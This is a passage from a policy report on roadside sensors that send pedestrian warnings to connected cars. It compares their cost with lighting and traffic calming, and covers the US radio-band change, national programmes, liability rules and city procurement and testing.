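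The share of cars with radios therefore depends on carmakers. U.S. DOT (2020) similarly assumed in its model of a national rollout that radios would come mainly with new cars and that owners would add them to only 5% to 10% of recent cars without one. In its 2023 plan, ITS America expected all new models to have radios no earlier than 2031 to 2036. If new cars then replaced 6% of the fleet each year, the share with radios would rise by 30 percentage points in about five years and by 80 points in about 13 years.

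On that schedule, the share is unlikely to reach 80% before the early 2040s. A roadside unit that a city installs in 2027 and replaces after ten years would never operate under the conditions in the table's last row. The result for 5% is a better guide to its early years. Robotaxis could raise the share sooner on some streets if their software used the messages, but they already have sensors on all sides and may gain less from each message.

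### Measures that work for every vehicle

A street lamp lights a pedestrian for every passing driver and camera, so the formula for lighting has no m:

crashes prevented = N × share in the dark × share of those avoided

The same applies to a signal that gives slow walkers more time, so both measures can deliver their full benefit in the first year.

There is no reliable figure for how many crashes a lamp prevents at an average crossing, but a break-even number can be calculated. If lighting costs $25,000 per crossing over ten years, including electricity, lighting 100 crossings costs $2.5 million. To match the connected system's cost of $610,000 per crash prevented at a 30% connected share, the lighting must prevent about four crashes in ten years. If 30% of the city's 400 crashes happen in the dark, those four are about 3% of the night-time crashes.

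The table repeats this calculation for other measures. The beacon cost is based on Vermont's price, and the head start cost on the assumption that every signal needs a new $5,000 controller. The other costs are rough assumptions.

| Measure at 100 sites | Assumed cost over ten years | Crashes it must prevent to match messages at 30% connected | The same at 80% connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start for pedestrians at signals | $0.5 million | 1 | 2 |
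| Flashing beacons | $1.5 million | 2 | 7 |
| Posts or planters to keep corners clear | $2 million | 3 | 9 |
| Better lighting | $2.5 million | 4 | 11 |
| Raised crossings | $3 million | 5 | 13 |

None of the measures in the table has to prevent more than 13 of the 400 crashes. Cheaper roadside equipment would raise that maximum only moderately. At $30,000 per crossing instead of $70,000, the connected system would cost $7 million over ten years, and the maximum would rise to about 21.

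A measure may fail to reach even a low threshold. The result of the federal evaluation of flashing beacons depended on the comparison group, so the beacons' true benefit could be large or zero.

The evidence for physically clearing corners is better. New York's injury rates with and without barriers imply a reduction of about a third. In the example city, that would prevent around 130 crashes in ten years. The comparison was not a randomised trial, and New York's corners may differ from those elsewhere. Even a tenth of that effect would prevent 13 crashes, more than the nine needed to match messages at an 80% connected share. The main drawback outside the budget is lost parking.

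A leading pedestrian interval gives pedestrians a head start by showing the walk signal a few seconds before turning traffic gets a green light. In five seconds, someone walking at 1.2 m/s gets 6 metres into the road, where a turning driver can see them more easily. *Leading pedestrian intervals* describes earlier evidence that this low-cost change reduces conflicts and crashes at some junctions. Its own method weighs the chance of a conflict against the delay to traffic, using the number of turning vehicles, crash history and junction layout. In a sample case, the head start was cost-effective.

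A raised crossing brings the road up to pavement height and works like a wide speed hump. It helps mainly by slowing cars, which can make a message unnecessary. In the earlier example of the man behind a van, a car at 30 km/h could stop in time without the message that a car at 50 km/h needed. Under the fourth-power model, a 10% fall in traffic speed means about 34% fewer fatal crashes. A new sign may not slow drivers that much, so the city may also have to pay for humps, narrower lanes or enforcement.

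The strongest argument against slower streets is the delay. If 10,000 vehicles a day cover 200 metres at 40 km/h instead of 50, each loses 3.6 seconds, for a total of ten hours a day. At $20 an hour, that comes to $73,000 a year for one site, far more than the equipment costs. This figure probably overstates the loss, since many drivers would only have reached the next red light sooner. But a city that values a few seconds at the same hourly rate as a long delay will find slower streets expensive.

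A lamp and a roadside sensor may prevent some of the same crashes, and whichever a city installs second would then achieve less than it would have alone. A lamp can't prevent some crashes, such as those in which a child runs out from between parked cars in daylight, but a message could help in those cases.

Messages are much easier to justify where a crossing already has a suitable detector. Suppose a city has bought cameras or radar to extend the crossing time, and adding a radio costs $10,000 per crossing plus $3,000 a year. Over ten years, 100 crossings would cost $4 million instead of $11 million. The cost per crash prevented would fall to about $220,000 if 30% of cars were connected, but would still be $1.3 million at 5%. A city could therefore buy detectors for its signals now, make sure they can report positions, and add radios once enough cars can use them.

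The Texas Department of Transportation has a guidebook that helps agencies choose among pedestrian treatments by expected crash reduction and benefit-cost ratio. A city could apply the same method, using its own crash records and prices in place of the assumptions above.

### Published benefit-cost studies

Independent evaluators had planned to calculate the costs, benefits and return on investment of Tampa's pilot, one of the country's largest trials. After delays and the pandemic, they made a qualitative assessment instead and did not produce a benefit-cost ratio.

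High benefit-cost ratios exist for warning systems at junctions, but not for pedestrian messages. *ITS for Safe Intersections* reports ratios of 16 to 39, based on reductions in crashes, for systems at 93 rural junctions in Minnesota, Missouri and North Carolina. These systems detect vehicles and alert drivers to traffic on the crossing road. U.S. DOT's *ITS for Intersection Safety* (2023) reports 17% to 27% fewer crashes from a study of such systems in the same three states. These results provide little evidence about pedestrians in cities.

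The same document estimates that pedestrian countdown signals reduced crashes at intersections in Charlotte and Philadelphia by 8%, with an expected benefit of $12,900 a year. This benefit does not depend on the share of connected vehicles either, because anyone at the crossing can read a countdown.

In the 2000s, the U.S. Department of Transportation's office for transport technology commissioned an analysis of a national network of connected roads and cars. The department assumed that the initial infrastructure would cost about $5 billion, and that fitting equipment in all new vehicles would cost over $1 billion a year once the programme was fully under way. The analysis was meant to help decide whether fewer crashes, shorter journeys and environmental and other benefits would justify these costs. A total for all these benefits could not show whether pedestrian messages alone are worth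 their cost.

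## Rules, responsibility and city planning

A city that installs roadside radios takes a side in a dispute over who is responsible for detecting a pedestrian hidden behind a van. It also depends on a radio standard that national regulators can change, and it may have to defend itself in court if a sensor fails.

### Whether cities should build for automated vehicles

Some laws already set safety requirements for the vehicle itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally" in the places it is approved for. The American braking standard, FMVSS 127, requires ordinary cars to use their own equipment to brake for pedestrians in the dark. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, told the Financial Times in 2017 that the company's cars communicate with the outside world only when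 they need to, because a permanent connection could be hacked.

If a vehicle must be safe on any street, public spending on roadside sensors seems unnecessary. It could even do harm if manufacturers responded by fitting weaker sensors to their cars and then sold those cars in cities without the roadside equipment.

The campaign group Transportation for America objects to current spending for a different reason. Its first principle is to design streets for safety over speed. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) urges Congress to drop a funding bill that he thinks reforms nothing. Slower streets protect people from cars whether the sensors are good or bad, though the group's argument is not about automated vehicles.

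ITS America takes the other side. Its president, Chace (2026), told a Senate subcommittee in *The Need for Speed* that radio messages can warn drivers of dangers beyond their line of sight, and that signals can already wait for someone who is still crossing. China Daily's *Smart cars, roads and online cloud integration urged to improve safety* quotes a speaker named Chen, who argues that communication matters more as vehicles become more capable, because they are better able to use a message to plan their driving.

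The members of Chace's organization include companies that sell this equipment. She cites a 33% fall in crashes in "some cities" that installed software to detect conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles. She does not name the cities or provide a comparison group, so regression to the mean could explain much of the fall.

An automated car can also deal with a parked van by slowing down. Assuming the 0.3-second reaction and firm braking of the earlier examples, a car driving at 36 km/h or less can stop for someone who steps out 10 metres ahead. For someone 5 metres ahead, the limit is about 23 km/h. Passing a 100-metre row of vans takes about 3 seconds longer at 36 km/h than at 50, and about 8 seconds longer at 23 km/h.

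Roadside sensors cannot safely recover those seconds, because a car should never speed up just because it has received no message. Messages therefore help mainly when a driver or program would otherwise go too fast, as many human drivers and perhaps some automated cars do.

Robotaxi companies have shown that they can operate without connected crossing equipment. Members of the industry association AVIA have driven more than 360 million autonomous miles on American public roads, and very few of those miles can have included a crossing that sends vehicles messages about pedestrians. The total does not measure how many collisions such messages would have prevented.

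The argument against building street sensors for automated vehicles is strong if the sensors only send messages, but it becomes weak if they also keep traffic stopped at a red light while slow pedestrians finish crossing.

If robotaxi companies benefit from a city's messages, they could help to pay for them. China's pilot programme set out to develop a business model that shares the benefits among state-owned platforms, carmakers, operators and technology companies, according to Yicai Global's *China rolls out vehicle-road-cloud integration trials across 20 cities*. But if a city charges a fee, a company can avoid it by ignoring the messages.

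### The American change of radio

In the United States, a roadside unit needs a licence to prevent interference with other radio services, such as those at airports. New York's transportation department spent 18 months obtaining licences for 450 units, according to USDOT's *Piloting Connected Vehicle Technology in New York City's Dense Urban Setting* (2022). The Federal Communications Commission, which issues the licences, later froze new applications while it reconsidered the whole radio band. Members of Congress complained that about 500 applications for roadside units were already waiting, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

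In November 2020, the FCC cut the radio band for transport from 75 megahertz to 30 and gave the rest to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi. It also made cellular-based C-V2X the only permitted technology, replacing the older short-range DSRC. In a letter that NTIA published, the federal transport department had objected that a smaller band would severely limit the messages vehicles could exchange. ITS America challenged the decision in court and lost in 2022.

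The final rules came four years later. The FCC (2024) gave owners of DSRC equipment two years to switch to C-V2X, and noted that the two kinds of radio cannot communicate with each other. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) sets the deadline at 14 December 2026, when the agency will delete all remaining DSRC roadside units from its licences. C-V2X units that the FCC approved early under waivers can stay in use, according to *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025), a guide from the industry association 5GAA.

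Old radios may remain in vehicles after the deadline, but they will have no roadside units to communicate with. The FCC expects owners to replace the radios or stop using them.

Of 124 active licence holders, 82 missed a 2022 deadline to confirm that they had left the lower part of the band, so their licences ended automatically. The FCC reinstated the licences in February 2025 and gave the holders 90 days to confirm.

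The smaller band matters especially for pedestrians. The Institute of Transportation Engineers told the FCC that shared detections and personal safety messages, the two kinds of message that report a person's position, "will likely be lost". The FCC replied that 30 megahertz is enough for basic safety services and asked the industry to test the limits of that band before requesting more.

A rough calculation suggests that C-V2X radios could carry the messages from one crossing. The Waterloo sensor nodes encoded their detections in 1 to 2 kilobytes, so ten messages a second would need at most 160 kilobits per second. That is about an eighth of the rate that Wu and colleagues measured over C-V2X radios. The radio channel could still be too crowded at a junction where dozens of cars are also transmitting.

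### What the change means for contracts

Cities should not count on compensation when a regulator makes their equipment obsolete. Utah's transport department told the FCC that owners of DSRC systems must be compensated, and ITS America (2021) asked for a reimbursement fund. Tennessee has had to plan for upgrades that cost more per unit than a new radio.

It could happen again with 5G-V2X, a newer radio that had no American spectrum when NHTSA (2024) reported to Congress on it. South Korea is already preparing to switch to it after years of slow progress with connected roads, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야*.

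A city can limit the damage from a change of radio standard by buying the radio as a separate part. If the detector, lamps and signal controller work without it, most of the crossing will keep running. The contract can fix the price of one radio replacement and require the detector to report positions in a published format that another supplier's radio can read. It should also name who obtains the licence, and the city could hold back part of the payment until the unit is registered and transmitting.

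Sending messages over the ordinary mobile network avoids the special band. ITS JPO (2026), the federal office for transport technology, describes a Michigan system that combines direct radio with network messages. The Waterloo results suggest that the network can be fast enough. But a city that uses it depends on a phone company, and the car needs an account with a service that relays the messages.

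### National programmes in late 2026

Governments have made different choices about radios and about who must install them. The entries for China below come mainly from 范's *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (2026), and the Japanese frequency comes from Telecompaper's *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips*.

| | Radio | Required in new cars | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | C-V2X at 5.9 GHz | No | Federal grants to states and research teams |
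| European Union | 5.9 GHz, with a choice of technology | No | EU grants towards national projects |
| China | C-V2X at 5.9 GHz | Not yet; a mandatory standard is being drafted | State and city spending in 20 pilot cities |
| Japan | 760 MHz, with C-V2X standards in preparation | No | National demonstration projects |

USDOT (2024) published the American V2X deployment plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, in August 2024. It sets goals rather than obligations and aims for nationwide deployment by 2036, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Reports differ on the goals for 2031. Highways News' *US DoT issues V2X deployment roadmap* gives 40% of the country's intersections, while a summary on Publicnow gives 50% of intersections with signals in the 75 largest metropolitan areas.

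Federal spending is far below what either goal would need. Arizona, Texas and Utah share $60 million in grants, and up to $17 million is available for the intersection safety prototypes described earlier. A further $20 million will go to a programme for sharing highway data. FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026) says this funding can cover a project's full cost. Chace puts the number of American traffic signals at over 350,000, and 40% of that is 140,000. Together, the three sums come to less than $700 for each of those junctions, which is less than the price of the radio.

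Some of the grants have produced working equipment. In May 2026, the Texas team demonstrated 15 uses of V2X to federal officials, on a test track and at sites in College Station and Houston. But long-term funding is undecided. The previous transport funding law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. NACTO, which represents city transport departments, reports in *BUILD America 250 proposes more of the same for federal transportation funding* that a House committee approved a successor by 62 votes to 2, but Davis reports that the full House never voted on it. NACTO says the bill would have left large gaps in cities' infrastructure funding.

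China has built more roadside equipment, but few of its new cars come with the technology to communicate with it. 范 reports that the country had over 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, and that all 20 pilot cities had installed sensors, radios and a central computing platform. But only 4.03% of new passenger cars sold in the first half of 2026 had C-V2X as standard, and the share of all cars on the road must be even lower.

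Coverage is also thinner than the full-area coverage that TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) describes in the 20 cities, since 11,000 units average at most 550 per city. Nanjing alone had planned to upgrade 3,700 intersections by 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024). Global Neighbours' *In Depth*, a reprinted Caixin report, explains that most Chinese cities cannot finance projects on Beijing's scale.

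Carmakers had little reason to fit radios while the national standards were voluntary. An executive at a supplier told 范 that some consider a large screen a better selling point. The government is now moving towards requiring the radios. A draft standard from July 2026 would require C-V2X in all new commercial coaches, lorries and tractor units 25 months after it takes effect, and an industry source says work has begun on a mandatory standard for vehicles in general. TechInsights forecasts that about 25% of vehicles will have C-V2X by 2030 if such mandates tighten.

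None of this guarantees that pedestrians will benefit. China's new-car rating programme will include six C-V2X tests from 2027, but those that 范 lists involve other vehicles and traffic signals, not people on foot. Li Keqiang, a leading engineer in the programme, expects its functions to reach cars through apps and dashboard displays in 2026 and to be linked with driving systems in 2027. Until they are linked, the driver has to notice the warning and react.

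China is also trying to standardise the street equipment. A draft that grades roadside infrastructure in the pilot cities was due for release in the first half of 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). Grades would let a carmaker know what to expect from a junction in a city where it has never tested.

In 2019 the European Commission proposed rules that favoured the short-range radio, but member states blocked them. EU law now reserves frequencies without prescribing the technology. Volkswagen has sold cars with the short-range radio since about 2020, but 范 reports that Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Mercedes have chosen C-V2X for the future. A European city may therefore need both radios on the same pole to reach every connected car.

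Toyota has sold cars with Japan's 760 MHz radio since 2015, so Japan faces a similar problem if it moves to C-V2X. India plans the broadest rule, which would require C-V2X in every new motor vehicle, including motorcycles, from October 2028. If India carries this out, the share of connected vehicles could rise much faster there than in countries that leave the choice to carmakers.

### Who is liable for a missed pedestrian

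If a roadside detector misses a pedestrian on a crossing and an automated car hits her, her simplest claim is usually against the vehicle's insurer or keeper. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. German law makes the keeper of a vehicle, automated or not, liable without proof of fault.

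The supplier of the detector may also be liable. A new EU directive on product liability covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume these points if the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. The directive mentions the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a service that can count as part of a product. A carmaker that builds roadside messages into its driving system might therefore be liable for errors in them.

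Cities have more protection, but it is limited. California's Government Code makes a public body liable for a dangerous condition of its property if an employee's negligence created it, or if the body knew about it in time to act. The lack of a traffic signal is not in itself a dangerous condition. By analogy, a city should face little risk of liability for not having a roadside sensor. It would face more if it installed a warning beacon, learned that its sensor had failed and left the beacon dark for months while drivers relied on it.

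Two New York cases show how a proper traffic study can help protect a city from liability. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), the state's highest court refused to hold Buffalo liable for the timing of a traffic light that the city had studied and approved. In *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), the same court upheld a verdict against New York City, which knew about speeding on a Brooklyn street but had not adequately studied ways to slow traffic. A city that records why it chose a site, a detector and an error limit should be better able to defend its decision than one that simply accepted a supplier's offer.

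How courts will apply these rules to pedestrian detectors is uncertain, because legislators and judges developed them mostly for signs, signals and road surfaces. Much would depend on how the car used the message:

| What happened | Who is most exposed | What the case would probably turn on |
|---|---|---|
| The detector missed her, and the car ignored the lack of a message | Vehicle's insurer, operator or maker | Whether the car should have detected her itself |
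| The unit reported an empty crossing, and the car sped up | Operator or maker, perhaps with the supplier | Whether the software should have relied on the report |
| The unit reported her correctly, and the car did not slow | Operator or maker | Why the software disregarded the message |
| The city knew for months that the sensor was faulty | City, along with the vehicle's side | What the city knew, and whether anyone relied on the sensor |
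| A software update made the detector worse | Supplier | Whether the supplier tested the update |

The city can reduce its exposure by publishing terms for its data which state that the messages are a reason to slow down, never to speed up. Its contract with the supplier can settle who pays for defects and require insurance. The contract divides the cost among the companies and the city, but it does not bind the injured woman. She also needs evidence, so the contract should state who keeps the detection logs and for how long, within the privacy limits discussed earlier.

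### Choosing sites

When traffic engineers rank crossings by risk, they correct for regression to the mean by combining each crossing's record with a prediction based on similar crossings:

expected crashes = w × P + (1 − w) × R, with w = 1 / (1 + kP)

P is the predicted number of crashes for a crossing with that traffic, speed and layout, and R is the recorded number. The constant k describes how much similar crossings differ. If k is 0.5, a crossing with one predicted crash and four recorded crashes has an expected 2.0 crashes. A crossing with three predicted and two recorded has an expected 2.4, so it should come first even though it has fewer recorded crashes.

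In a letter supporting the House funding bill, MARS objects that safety programmes based on crash history act only after tragedies. The formula partly avoids this problem, because a wide, fast road with no recorded crashes can still rank high. Chace recommends near-miss data as another early sign. These data are useful for comparing crossings that already have cameras, but a city that relied on them would tend to keep investing in the same places.

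The city then needs to match the equipment to the cause of the crashes, with street lights where most happen in the dark and roadside sensors where an obstruction it cannot remove blocks the view.

Equally equipped districts may not benefit equally, because warning messages reach only connected vehicles. Suppose two districts each have 20 pedestrian crashes a year at equipped crossings, but 30% of vehicles are connected in the first and only 10% in the second, where people drive older cars. Under the assumptions used earlier, messages would prevent 0.9 crashes a year in the first district and 0.3 in the second. Lamps and longer crossing times do not depend on connected vehicles, so they should come first in districts with older cars. Publishing the ranked list of sites, with a reason for every exception, would let residents check whether their district has been passed over.

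Access for disabled people should shape the design from the start. In 2020, a federal judge found that New York had violated disability law because more than 95% of its junctions with signals had no sound or vibration for blind pedestrians. A smart crosswalk that only flashes its lights would also fail blind pedestrians. The detection zone must include the ramp where a wheelchair user waits, and the push button should stay because a detector can miss people. Disabled residents can find such faults on a site visit before the city approves the plans.

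Cities can also prepare for equipment without buying it. Beijing has drafted rules that reserve space for roadside equipment when roads are built or renovated. An empty duct and a spare power connection cost little to add while the street is dug up, and they can serve a street lamp even if the city never buys a sensor.

### From acceptance test to removal

The city should test each crossing itself before it pays in full, even if the radio is certified. Federal staff helped test vehicle radios for conformity with industry standards at an event in Maryland in 2026, but such tests do not show whether a detector finds people.

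As calculated earlier, a detector that misses nobody in 300 crossings probably misses fewer than 1% of people. The city might test adults, children, wheelchair users and people with strollers separately, by day and by night. Those eight tests would require 2,400 crossings, which would take 60 hours at 90 seconds each. A 5% limit requires only 59 crossings per test, or about 12 hours in all. A sensible compromise is to apply the 1% limit at one site of each type and the 5% limit at the rest. If the city closes the road, real children can take part, which was not possible in the dangerous scenes of the federal competition.

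The test should also check whether reported positions are accurate. In New York, staff taped laser pointers to test vehicles and chalked the laser spots on the road, so that drivers could return to exactly the same place and compare the recorded locations. For a crossing, the city could survey a few chalk marks, ask someone to stand on each and compare the surveyed positions with those in the messages. Repeating this every year would reveal a pole that has twisted.

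Testing for false alarms takes time but doesn't require volunteers. Three days without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a day, if the crossing is as busy as usual. To check the lamps, an engineer should measure the light on a vertical surface at a child's height as well as an adult's.

The city should publish each crossing's missed detections by day and by night, false alarms per day and hours out of service. Vehicle makers need these figures to decide how much to trust a crossing's messages. The EU's AI Act will similarly require suppliers of high-risk systems, which can include safety components in traffic management, to state in the instructions how accurate those systems are.

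Maintenance terms should focus on how quickly someone notices a failure. If a unit fails silently twice a year and a technician checks it monthly, each failure goes unnoticed for 15 days on average, so the unit is out of action for 8% of the year, not counting repair time. An automatic daily check reduces that to about one day a year. New York's agreements with its partners covered delivery targets and compliance with specifications. A city that expects cars to use its messages also needs a repair deadline and a penalty for missing it.

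Each unit should also have an end date. After five years, the city could review the published error rates and the share of passing vehicles that receive the unit's messages, and renew the radio only if enough vehicles receive them. Otherwise, the contract should cover the cost of removing the unit from the pole, cancelling its licence and certificate, and telling vehicle operators that the messages will stop.
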